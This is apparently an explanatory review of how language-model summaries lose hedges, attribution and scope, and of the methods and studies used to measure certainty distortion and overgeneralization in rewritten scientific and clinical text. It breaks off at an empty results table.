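# Preservation of uncertainty and provenance when language models compress evidence

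## What a summary can lose while its facts stay correct

People use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to shorten research papers, hospital notes, news and long conversations. Research on the accuracy of these summaries has mostly looked for hallucinations, which are statements that the model made up or that contradict the source. A summary without hallucinations can still mislead if it states a tentative claim firmly or leaves out who made the claim. Research on preserving uncertainty is about whether a shortened text keeps the doubt expressed in the original, while research on provenance is about the record that lets a reader trace a claim back to the passage it came from.

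### An invented trial

The following passage is invented, as are the drug and the research group in it.

> In March 2024 the Lindqvist group reported a trial of Drug X in 212 adults with recurrent depression. The group found that Drug X may reduce relapse and graded the evidence as low-certainty.

A model asked to give the main point in one line might return "Drug X reduces relapse." Every word has a basis in the passage, but the summary leaves out five things.

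The summary drops "may", which is a hedge, a word or phrase that lowers expressed certainty (how sure a text makes a claim sound, whether or not it is true). Without the hedge, a possibility reads as an established effect. The summary also leaves out the group behind the claim and the trial it rests on, so a reader who knew the group's earlier work can't use that knowledge to weigh the result. It widens the population from 212 adults with recurrent depression to anyone who might relapse, including teenagers. Researchers call this overgeneralization, stating a finding for a wider population, time or setting than the source supports. The missing date would matter to anyone who knew of a larger trial from 2025. The summary also omits the grade "low-certainty", a formal rating from medical reviewing which means that further studies could well change the answer. The grade overlaps with "may",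 which a writer can put in front of almost anything, but it also conveys a judgment about the quality of the studies.

A summary can keep attribution while losing provenance, or the reverse. "According to the Lindqvist group, Drug X reduces relapse" has an attribution, but a reader would have to search for the trial. "Drug X reduces relapse", with a link to the trial report, has provenance but no attribution, and the link doesn't restore the missing "may".

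Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a real example from a chest X-ray report in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. The radiologist had written that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other conditions, might explain an enlarged space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the sentence and attributed the enlarged space to the disease without qualification. The paper defines certainty distortion as a change in expressed certainty during a rewrite meant to preserve meaning, and calls an increase inflation and a decrease deflation.

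### Truth, calibration and preserved certainty

Suppose a later trial with 5,000 patients establishes that Drug X reduces relapse. The one-line summary would then be true, but it would still be a bad summary of the March 2024 passage, which did not justify that much confidence. Conversely, if the Lindqvist group had fabricated its data, "Drug X may reduce relapse" would be a faithful summary of a worthless source. Preserving a source's certainty is therefore separate from being true, and a reader can check it by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about Drug X.

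Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between stated confidence and how often claims stated with that confidence are true. If a model attaches 90 percent confidence to a hundred claims and ninety of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level. A single sentence can't show whether a model is well calibrated. A model might have seen a dozen other trials of Drug X in training that gave it good reason for confidence, and written "reduces" because of them. Its confidence could be perfectly calibrated even though its summary misreported the source.

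Belem and colleagues treat expressed certainty as separate from both factuality and calibration. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, make the same distinction for clinical notes. They set aside the model's internal confidence and examine only whether the uncertainty already in the notes is preserved. The word "faithful" can obscure this distinction because it has more than one meaning. In most work on summaries, it means true to the source document. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), it means that the hedges in a model's answer match the model's own confidence. A summary could be faithful in the second sense while ignoring the source's hedges altogether.

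### How a model shortens a text

A language model writes a summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the instruction, the source and the summary so far. The system then picks one and adds it to the text. After "Drug X", both "may" and "reduces" are plausible, and which one appears depends on these probabilities. This basic procedure doesn't mark any words as ones the summary must keep, and it doesn't record which source sentence each summary sentence is based on unless developers add that feature.

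This kind of compression is abstractive, meaning the model writes new sentences. Extractive compression copies selected sentences from the source, which preserves their wording but drops any context in the sentences around them. An extractive system would probably take the second sentence of the invented passage, "The group found that Drug X may reduce relapse." The summary would keep the hedge "may", but readers couldn't tell who "the group" is, and it would lose the population, date and grade, which are in neighbouring sentences.

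On average, extraction stays closer to the source. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) compared the approaches on retrieved documents and found that extractive summaries were the most faithful, while abstractive ones came closest to the wording of reference answers. Extracting first and then rewriting was about as faithful as extraction alone and came somewhat closer to the reference wording. However, the faithfulness scores came from an automatic checker, and it is unclear whether such a checker would detect a missing "may".

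### Why a check for false statements may pass the line

Most of this work uses two kinds of automatic checker, entailment models and model judges. An entailment model takes two texts and classifies the first as supporting the second, contradicting it or leaving it open. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) applied one to 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, with the trial record as the first text and each summary sentence as the second. A model judge is a language model that scores another model's output, usually against written criteria.

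On a strict reading, either should reject "Drug X reduces relapse". Under the usual standard, given in the rubric in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), a consistent summary contains only statements that follow from the source. "Drug X may reduce relapse" can be true when "Drug X reduces relapse" is false, so the first does not entail the second, and the correct label for the pair is "leaves open".

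Language models have not always made that inference correctly. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty wrote 900 sentence pairs for *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023). In each pair, the first sentence contained an adverb such as "allegedly" or "possibly" and the second left it out. The best model, an early GPT-4, labelled 70 percent of the pairs correctly, and the others scored between 5 and 38 percent. People found the study's inferences trivial and got about 98 percent right across all types. These models are now obsolete, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

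Newer checkers can miss a lost hedge for reasons that have less to do with logic. One is that they average over sentences. In *PrefixNLI* (2025), a summary's faithfulness score is the share of its sentences that an entailment model accepts, so a ten-sentence summary in which one sentence has lost its hedge scores 90 percent even if the checker catches it. Another is that the judge may never see the source, and without it a claim like "Drug X reduces relapse" doesn't look wrong. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran three judges with and without the source text on a benchmark of claims with known labels. The judges' balanced accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.59 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, to 0.78 to 0.80 with it.

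The criteria for judging summaries can also allow these losses. The prompt for a strict judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026) says that "only factual content matters" and accepts stylistic paraphrase. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as consistent if it omits details or uses broader terms but keeps the original meaning. Those rules are sensible for most summaries, but they allow a summary of the invented passage to omit the date and the 212 adults, and they leave the judge to decide whether "may" is content or style.

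In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026), an independent researcher, studied the notes that AI agents store as memory after a conversation, and asked two Claude models whether each note would mislead a later reader. A human labeller had marked twenty notes as misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed fourteen of them and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 missed ten. When the models explained why they had passed a note, they wrote that it captured the "core fact". This is weak evidence because it rests on twenty notes, one labeller and one wording of the question, but a larger experiment had similar results. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small edits to claims and had three people confirm which edits made a claim stronger than its evidence supported. They then tested seven models as judges, none of them a leading laboratory's strongest. The judges changed their verdict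 for 21 percent of removed hedges, the lowest rate of any edit that should have mattered, and for about 45 percent of strengthened quantifiers, such as "some" changed to "all".

Measures of overall similarity are even less sensitive to changes in confidence. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) reports a test in which adding "might" to a claim gave a similarity score of 0.92 with the original, while a paraphrase with the same confidence scored 0.90.

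Some recent rubrics explicitly require checkers to look for changes in certainty. The checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions on certainty, including one about dropped words such as "may" and "suggests". The checklist in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) has separate items for invented facts, certainty, and lost conditions or exceptions.

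### Leaving a claim out and stating it without its hedge

A summary of the invented passage could also omit Drug X entirely. The reader would then know less than the source offered, whereas the unhedged restatement "Drug X reduces relapse" gives the reader a belief that the source does not justify, with no sign that anything is missing.

Omitted findings and changed levels of doubt need separate counts. Du and colleagues pair each finding in a clinical note with its expression of doubt, such as "pneumonia" with "possible". They first check whether the finding appears in the rewritten text, and compare the level of doubt only if it does. A low combined score could mean either that the model left out the pneumonia or stated it as certain. If the score counted only hedges weakened or removed from findings that remain, a model could do well by leaving out everything uncertain. Kwon describes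 the same problem in memory systems, where a system that stores very little has few notes to flag, and therefore reports how often a system stored nothing alongside how often its notes were flagged.

Du and colleagues consider turning a tentative statement into a definite one the most dangerous distortion. That seems right for many notes, but it can't be right for all of them. If "cannot exclude pulmonary embolism" becomes "pulmonary embolism", a patient may be treated for a clot that isn't there, but if the phrase disappears, nobody may order the scan. Omissions can also bias a summary in which every sentence is accurate, for example when it keeps "may reduce relapse" but drops "may damage the liver". An entailment model that checks each sentence of the summary can't detect this, because the missing claim isn't there to check. Williams therefore uses separate human ratings for missing outcomes,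 unsupported claims and selective reporting.

The two failures sometimes overlap. In the invented passage, the grade of evidence has its own sentence. If a model leaves out that sentence, it omits a statement and also makes the sentence before it sound stronger.

### When a qualifier can go

Every summary leaves something out, so a rule against losing any qualifier would forbid summaries. Kwon tried a mechanical version of this rule, which gave a warning whenever a stored note kept a noun but lost its modifier. The warning appeared on 86 of 89 notes that were fine.

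Losing a hedge does not always make a sentence misleading. Chen and colleagues had annotators look at 58 sentences that had lost a hedge, and for ten of them the majority did not agree that the new sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. How often qualifiers are lost also depends on the kind of text. Among 29 bad memory notes that Kwon drew from business email, 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims, and only two had lost a hedge, a source or a similar limit. Among bad notes from conversations written to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 had lost such a qualifier. Qualifiers mostly mattered little in ordinary email, which dealt with undisputed facts such as who was attending a meeting.

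Which omissions matter depends largely on the summary's purpose. Kwon writes that a news summary "is doing its job" when it drops the phrase "according to the AP", but an agent's memory that drops it loses the only means of checking the claim later. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its rubric allows a summary to leave out peripheral details, such as the number of researchers or the name of their institution, but requires it to preserve the strength of the claim.

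A summary can reasonably omit a qualifier if readers would draw the same conclusion without it or could find it nearby. A line of text can omit the date if it appears at the top of the page, and the name Lindqvist if a link leads to the trial report. "One 2024 trial in adults suggests, weakly, that Drug X reduces relapse" omits the name, the exact number and the formal grade, but most readers would still believe the claim to about the right degree. It takes twelve words, compared with four for "Drug X reduces relapse". If there is room for only five, a patient can still see from "Drug X may reduce relapse" that the question is open, but a panel writing treatment guidelines would also need the grade and the population.

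## How changes in expressed certainty are measured

To measure how often a model changes the certainty of a claim, researchers have to score hundreds or thousands of rewrites, which is too slow and expensive to do entirely by hand. The automatic methods differ mainly in whether they examine single words, single sentences, or the source and the rewrite side by side.

### Word lists

The simplest method searches the source and the rewrite for words such as "may" and "suggests", and reports a lost hedge if only the source contains any. FACTWASH, Kwon's tool for checking agents' stored notes, works this way. It matches each sentence in a note to the source sentence that shares the most content words with it, then checks separately for hedges, attribution, negation and conditions. For hedges, it also checks the neighbouring source sentences, because people often add their doubt afterwards, as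 in "Alice has admin. Not sure though." If no source sentence matches, the tool returns "uncheckable" rather than a pass.

To test whether the lists find the right words, Kwon used 105,596 sentences from biomedical papers, encyclopedia articles and news in which other researchers had already marked such expressions. Kwon searched some of the documents for terms missing from the lists and computed the scores below on the rest. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that the annotators had also marked, recall is the share of marked sentences that the list flagged, and F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

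| Property | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Conditions | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Hedges | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The attribution list missed half of the attributed sentences. Kwon's explanation is that English has a small, stable set of words for "not", so a list of them can be nearly complete, while people can express doubt or credit a source in any number of ways. Consistent with this, three new terms raised recall for negation from 0.88 to 0.94, after which no other candidate met the standard Kwon had set in advance. The same search raised recall for hedges from 0.47 to 0.66, but the remaining misses had little in common. The tool missed phrases such as "scuttlebutt" and "my sense is".

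Adding terms to the tool's list didn't help much with new phrasings. Kwon wrote a set of unusual phrasings and added forty terms to catch them, which raised recall on that set from 25 to 92 percent. On a second set, written afterwards, recall was 14 percent. Three more rounds of additions raised it to 29 percent, a gain of two phrasings out of fourteen. One of the two was "sources say", which the tool had missed because its list contained "says" and "said" but not "say".

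A language model can recognize a hedge that isn't on any list. Kwon gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one sentence at a time and asked whether the sentence contained a hedge or an attribution. The model had to quote the words it relied on, and the program discarded any answer that quoted words not in the sentence. On 200 sentences for each property, recall rose from 0.62 to 0.79 for hedges and from 0.45 to 0.60 for attribution, with almost no change in precision. The model still missed two in five attributed sentences.

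Checking for hedges can also miss changes in certainty. In one radiology example from Belem and colleagues, the report described a finding as "concerning for pneumonia" and the rewrite said it indicated "a strong likelihood of pneumonia". Both versions contain a hedge, so a check for lost hedges would pass the rewrite. In another pair, "We show" became "Our analysis proves", with no hedge in either version. Word lists are still useful where missing a change is worse than raising a false alarm. FACTWASH flagged 19 of the 20 misleading notes that Kwon had also shown to two Claude models, far more than either model caught, although about a quarter of its flags were wrong.

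### Marking types of uncertainty

Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, made an early attempt to measure how uncertainty passes from an article into its summary, and knew of no previous work on the question. They collected 150 articles of 600 to 700 words from an education news site and a self-help blog, and had GPT-4 summarize each in at most 200 words. GPT-4 then marked the uncertain expressions in both texts and sorted them into five types:

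- epistemic, for a lack of knowledge ("It may be raining")
- doxastic, for beliefs ("He believes that the Earth is flat")
- investigation, for a question under study ("We examined the role of...")
- condition ("If it rains, we'll stay in")
- dynamic, for variability or change (their example is "I have to go").

For each mark in a summary, a program found the most similar stretch of 20 to 30 words in the article and checked whether that stretch had a mark of the same type. Of 632 marks in the summaries, 426 had a match, for a precision of 0.67. The matched stretches of the articles contained 865 marks, which gives a recall of 0.49.

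The summaries were about a quarter of the articles' length and had to leave a lot out, so we can't conclude that GPT-4 lost half of the articles' doubt. GPT-4's marking of uncertainty was also unreliable. Two linguists reviewed 15 articles and found that it had got 58.8 percent of the details right, counting the words marked, their part of speech and the type of uncertainty. After GPT-4 revised its work using the linguists' explanations, its accuracy on two new articles was 80.4 percent.

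A deeper problem is that the type of an expression is only weakly related to its strength. If "may" became "almost certainly", the scheme could count this as a match, since both are epistemic. If "researchers believe that X" became "X may be true", it would count this as a mismatch, though a reader might be about equally doubtful after either. The metrics that Du and colleagues designed for clinical notes avoid this problem by comparing levels of doubt about the same finding.

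### Scoring one sentence at a time

A classifier trained on sentences that people have rated for certainty can score a new sentence without using a word list. To measure a change, researchers score the source and the rewrite separately and take the difference.

Belem and colleagues tested several classifiers based on SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers. Pei and Jurgens built some of them in 2021, and others were reconstructed from a design that Wuehrl and colleagues published in 2024. Each classifier returns a probability that a sentence is certain and a probability that it is uncertain, and the difference between the two is a score from −1 to 1. To test the classifiers, the team had GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make small edits to 400 scientific findings, producing a less certain, a more certain and an equally certain version of each.

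The better classifiers' median scores fell by between 0.75 and 1.93 when a finding became weaker, but hardly moved when it became stronger, apparently because ordinary scientific sentences already score close to the maximum. One classifier gave a 0.997 probability of "certain" to a sentence saying that findings "suggested the importance" of a disease process, and 0.999 to a version saying that they "strongly support" it. A study that relied on this classifier would tend to undercount increases in certainty, which are usually what researchers are looking for.

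Numerical ratings from a language model have a similar weakness. The team had gpt-5.4-nano, a very small OpenAI model, rate sentences from 0 to 1, and the median difference between original and edited versions was about zero. The model often gave a sentence the same score with and without "strongly" or "potentially". *Preserving What Matters* (2026) reports that model judges' scores for whole summaries also cluster together in several languages.

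The same small model did much better when given both versions at once and asked which was more certain. It consistently picked the right one for 52 of 100 weakened findings and 69 of 100 strengthened ones. So a good part of the difficulty comes from judging a sentence on its own.

### Comparing the source and the rewrite

The main method of Belem and colleagues builds on this result. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. For a source and its rewrite, the difference is

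δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

A positive δ is inflation and a negative δ is deflation. The paper also uses "certainty distortion" for the share of pairs in which δ ≠ 0. If three of ten rewrites express more certainty than their sources and one expresses less, certainty distortion is 40 percent, with 30 points from inflation and 10 from deflation. Inflation and deflation would partly cancel in an average of δ, but both add to this rate. However, the rate counts a barely noticeable change as much as a drastic one.

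Nobody can observe c directly, so the method estimates only the direction and rough size of δ. The judge is gpt-5.4-mini, another small OpenAI model. It receives the two texts as "Text A" and "Text B", with no indication of which is the source. It is prompted to reason about the wording and then choose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". Because the order of the texts can affect a model's choice, the program then swaps them and runs the judge again.

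Suppose the source is "Drug X may reduce relapse" and the rewrite is "Drug X reduces relapse". In the first call, the source is Text A, and the judge answers "Clearly B". In the second, the rewrite is Text A, and the judge answers "Slightly A". The judge rates the rewrite as more certain both times, so the program keeps the weaker answer. The pair scores +1 on a scale from −2 to 2 and counts as inflation. If the second answer had been "Slightly B", the judge would have picked the rewrite in the first call and the source in the second, and the program would have counted the pair as a tie.

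Such conflicts affected 7 to 13 percent of scientific paraphrases, depending on the model that wrote them, and 10 to 18 percent of rewrites in newspaper style. When GPT-5.1, a stronger model, reviewed the conflicting cases, it labeled about half of them ties and gave inconsistent answers for another third. Treating them as ties therefore seems reasonable.

The team tried the judge on 100 pairs from each edited set, using an earlier prompt with three possible answers instead of five.

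| Intended change | Rewrite more certain | Rewrite less certain | Tie | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 | 62 | 25 |
| Weaker | 0 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| Stronger | 91 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The judge never got the direction of a real change wrong, but it found a change in 13 of the 100 pairs that were supposed to be equal, more often upward than downward. A model that preserved certainty perfectly might therefore still get a distortion rate of around 13 percent. This figure is rough because the sample is small and some of the "equal" pairs may have differed. Three of the researchers labelled 150 of the edited pairs and agreed well on the weaker and stronger versions but poorly on the equal ones.

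### How far readers agree

Belem and colleagues then compared the judge with human readers. They chose 240 pairs, each a scientific finding and a model's rewrite of it, and recruited 138 adults in the United States with university degrees. They excluded nine who failed quality checks. The remaining 129 each rated 20 pairs on the same five-point scale, giving about eleven ratings per pair.

The annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was about 0.25. The researchers also measured how well each annotator's ratings matched the average of everyone else's, using a rank correlation (Kendall's tau-b) that runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. The average annotator scored 0.34, the judge scored 0.47, and the strongest classifier scored 0.16 lower than the judge.

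This supports using the judge in place of one randomly chosen reader, which is a modest standard. One reader's ratings include that person's slips and habits, and a panel of eleven would be a better guide than either the reader or the judge. The study also used only scientific findings, but the judge later scored radiology sentences. At least one of its radiology scores looks wrong. In the source, fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude", and in the rewrite, it was hard to tell whether there was any. The judge gave the rewrite +2, the largest possible increase in certainty, though both sentences leave the question open. The pair appears in the paper as an example of disagreement between the judge and a classifier, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

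People agree so little on certainty scores that many pairs have no single right answer. A score of +1 is therefore best read as a prediction about the average reader, and a particular doctor or journalist might see no change. Rates over hundreds of pairs are more dependable because random disagreements partly cancel out, but a bias that affects the judge's score on every pair does not. For example, the judge may favor text from OpenAI models, its own family, which produced some of the rewrites. The team therefore repeated the scoring with a classifier, which found fewer changes overall but ranked the OpenAI models in the same order.

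Training annotators can raise agreement. Pei and Jurgens reached an alpha of 0.57 after several rounds of annotation, though people who have learned shared rules may no longer interpret text as the public does. A single annotator can also be inconsistent. Kwon labelled 40 stored notes a second time, in a new order and without seeing the first labels, and only 28 got the same label.

People disagree most about small differences in certainty, so the measured distortion rate depends heavily on where researchers set the threshold. For newspaper-style rewrites, the rate was between 44 and 75 percent, depending on the model, when every detected change counted, but between 4 and 16 percent when only "clearly" different pairs did. Clear increases in certainty still outnumbered clear decreases for four of the five models, so the direction of the bias is better established than its size.

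### Checklists

A checklist judge answers narrower questions about a source and its summary. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, a model answers thirty questions, six in each of five groups, scoring each from 1 to 10. A program averages the scores within each group, and a small neural network trained on human-labelled English examples uses the five averages to classify the summary as faithful or unfaithful.

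One group of questions is called "Certainty Calibration", although it concerns whether certainty is preserved, not whether it is calibrated. Its questions cover unsupported words such as "proves", confusion between "likely" and "possible", and summaries that present a particular study's claim as a broader consensus. The group's average is an imperfect measure of certainty. Four of the six questions are about faults and two are about merits, so the average makes sense only if the judge scores them all in the same direction. Each of the other four groups also includes at least one question about overstated certainty.

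The paper tested only the final verdict. On summaries in eight languages, with a large Qwen3 model as the judge, balanced accuracy averaged 74.9 percent with the checklist and 70.1 percent with a direct question. Human annotators labelled whether each summary was faithful overall but did not label certainty separately, so the accuracy of those six answers is unknown.

Results also depend heavily on how the questions are written and combined. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* tested this on answers and news summaries that people had labelled as faithful or not. A Claude judge passed 81 percent of the faithful texts when it gave only a verdict, 75 percent when it read ten points as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, and 41 percent when it answered the same ten points as separate questions and a single "no" meant failure. Small errors add up under that last rule. If each of ten questions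 wrongly rejected 5 percent of faithful texts, and the errors were independent, only about 60 percent of those texts would pass.

Human labels helped correct the strictness. After a model used 48 labelled examples to revise the ten questions, the pass rate for faithful texts outside those examples rose from 43 to 71 percent, while the share of unfaithful texts caught fell only from 91 to 89 percent. Studies that report how many summaries "preserve certainty" are therefore hard to compare unless they used the same questions and the same rule for combining the answers.

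### Whole documents

Most of these methods work best on a pair of sentences that make the same claim. In a longer text, the judge first has to find the claim. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* avoids this search by specifying the claim in advance. The judge receives the document, the claim and the summary, and returns one label from a set that includes a label for a claim that is present but weakened. This approach works only if the researchers already know which claim matters.

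Belem and colleagues added a matching step to their pairwise judge so it could score rewrites of 500 research abstracts and 800 radiology reports. For abstracts, the judge lists the claims that appear in both texts and compares the certainty of each. For radiology, it compares each sentence of the rewrite with the original report. If something in the rewrite has no basis in the source, the judge returns "N/A" instead of a score.

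A mistake in matching can look like a change in certainty. For example, the judge might compare a summary's conclusion with a tentative sentence from the introduction instead of the firm one in the results. Claims that the summary omits are left out of the count and would need to be counted separately.

There is much less evidence that this version works. For radiology, the team made 160 test pairs from 20 reports by rewriting sentences to sound equally certain, more certain or less certain. The judge's assessments generally tracked the intended changes, especially the larger ones. But the team used the same pairs to improve the prompt, and no independent annotators rated them. The team did not run a test like this on the version for abstracts.

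## Scientific findings that become stronger and broader in summaries

The one-line summary "Drug X reduces relapse" was both more certain and more general than the invented passage behind it. These two changes don't always go together. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a paper reported a correlation between fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight and unhealthy ways of controlling weight. The public version was more general, because it was about parents and kids, but less certain, because it claimed only that such talk "could" lead to eating disorders. It also changed the finding in a third way, by turning a correlation into a cause.

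### Broader conclusions

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to find out how often models broaden findings. The summaries covered abstracts in 4,300 cases and full articles in 600. Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals, including the *Lancet*, and half from journals covering several sciences, such as *Nature*.

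Two specialists classified each text's conclusions as "restricted" or "generalized". Any one of three features made a text generalized:

- a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category without a quantifier such as "many" ("parental warmth is protective")
- a result in the present tense, since the past tense ties a result to the people in the study
- a recommendation for action ("CBT should be recommended for OCD patients").

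A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, recoded 100 of them. Agreement was high, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect. People agree much less about certainty, probably because they judge it partly by impression, while tense and quantifiers are visible in the grammar.

The clearest results are for the 100 medical abstracts, which all ten models summarized. Only 20 of these abstracts had a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many summaries had one when the prompt asked only for a summary.

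| Model | Tested as | Generalized summaries out of 100 | Change from the abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | older | 19 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | older | 34 | +14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | older | 50 | +30 |
| Llama 2 70B | older | 51 | +31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | newer | 31 | +11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | newer | 40 | +20 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | newer | 41 | +21 |
| DeepSeek | newer | 46 | +26 |
| ChatGPT-4o | newer | 65 | +45 |
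| Llama 3.3 70B | newer | 89 | +69 |

The paper's best-known figure, overgeneralization in 26 to 73 percent of cases, is the range for the last three models in the table on medical abstracts, across three prompts. These were the worst models, and most of the others did better. Of the 100 abstracts from the other journals, 88 already had a generalized conclusion, so the models had little room to broaden them.

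Almost all the changes made the claims broader. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted abstracts and narrowed 3 of the 20 generalized ones. The older models' most common change was adding a generic, which GPT-4 Turbo did in 51 of its 200 summaries. Recommendations were rare, and all four older models dropped more of them than they added.

Some of the broader summaries could affect treatment. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, at two specific weekly doses, in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. The summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added a claim about safety that was not in the abstract's conclusion. Other changes were slight, although a summary counts once in the totals either way. One abstract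 reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers in adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated".

The coding also has no category for causation. An abstract about women with a history of diabetes in pregnancy reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the change from association to cause is surely bigger. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024) examined that change directly by having models write news headlines from abstracts that reported correlations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely to imply a cause.

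Peters and Chin-Yee also recommend Claude for summarizing science, because none of the three Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. The evidence for recommending Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak. It raised the number of generalized conclusions from 20 to 40, while ChatGPT-4.5, which they count among the overgeneralizing models, reached 41. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, on either side of the usual cutoff of 0.05. Their methods section sets a stricter cutoff of 0.025, which neither result meets.

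### The comparison with expert summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of full articles with summaries by human experts. They chose 100 reports of clinical studies that had been summarized in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest by medical experts for other experts. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each article four times, and ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek once each, for a total of 600 summaries. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain a generalized conclusion, but the experts' summaries were not. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

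An odds ratio of 4.85 means that generalized conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common in the model summaries as in the expert ones. If 20 percent of the expert summaries had a generalized conclusion, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21 for the model summaries, which is a rate of 55 percent, or 2.7 times as high. The odds ratio also varies widely by model. The paper's regression results imply a ratio of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo used through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

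*Journal Watch* is a demanding standard because its writers know the field and have little reason to make findings sound exciting. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that university press officers might do worse. The analysis also doesn't adjust for length. One generalized statement is enough for a whole text to be classified as generalized, so a longer summary has more chances to be classified that way.

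Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects more basically that what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for. A patient reading about a drug wants to know what it does now, and a summary entirely in the past tense wouldn't help much. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that many generalizations are justified and sometimes necessary, and they did not check whether the evidence supported the ones they counted. They answer that someone who asks only for a summary should get the original's scope. This is a reasonable rule for measurement, but it means their rates measure departures from the source, some of which are harmless. Nobody has sorted the 4,900 summaries by whether they would mislead a reader.

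### How people and models read generics

Whether a generic claim misleads depends partly on the reader. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" could be about some statins or all of them, and about some patients or everyone who takes one, so readers have to infer how broadly it applies.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how different readers interpret scientific findings worded in different ways. They wrote each of 18 findings from psychology and medicine as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Each participant saw every finding in one of the three forms and rated, on five-point scales, how widely it applied and how credible it was. The participants were 192 people with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 with higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. The researchers also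 ran the survey 50 times each on ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

The table shows how far each group's ratings of the generics differed from those of laypeople, in points on the scale.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Scientists therefore read generics more narrowly than the public, and the two models read them more broadly than either group. Even a summary that copies a scientist's generic word for word could lead a lay reader to believe a broader claim than the scientist intended.

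Across all groups, people and models rated past-tense findings 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, and hedged findings 0.30 points lower. They rated past-tense findings 0.05 points more credible than generics, and hedged findings 0.14 points less credible. The past tense is at best a partial remedy, because laypeople still took past-tense findings to apply much more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Changing a generic to the past tense lowered the two models' breadth ratings less than laypeople's, and may not have lowered them at all.

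The survey also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant effect of medium size. Of the people who chose one, 64 percent preferred "this study suggests" and 6 percent preferred the bare generic. DeepSeek mostly agreed with the majority. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 26 of its 50 runs, and in one explanation it wrote that hedging can "dilute the message". Its choices fit the overgeneralization in the summaries, but a model's survey answers are weak evidence about why it writes as it does. The models' ratings may also have been better grounded than those of most participants. DeepSeek often justified a high rating by citing related research, and a high rating may be right for a finding as well studied as the effect of statins.

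Models don't always overrate evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models rated the strength of evidence in papers on microbes and cancer, and most ratings were within one level of the experts' consensus. But a model that can judge the strength of evidence when asked may still not convey it in a summary.

### More certain claims

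Belem and colleagues measured certainty with the pairwise judge described in the previous section, so their results don't depend on tense or generics. They gave five models 397 single-sentence findings from published papers. One prompt asked for a paraphrase, and the other asked the model to imagine being a *New York Times* journalist and rewrite the finding as one publishable sentence. The table shows how often the judge detected any change in certainty, and the number of increases per decrease across both tasks.

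| Model | Changed in paraphrase | Changed in news rewrite | Increases per decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
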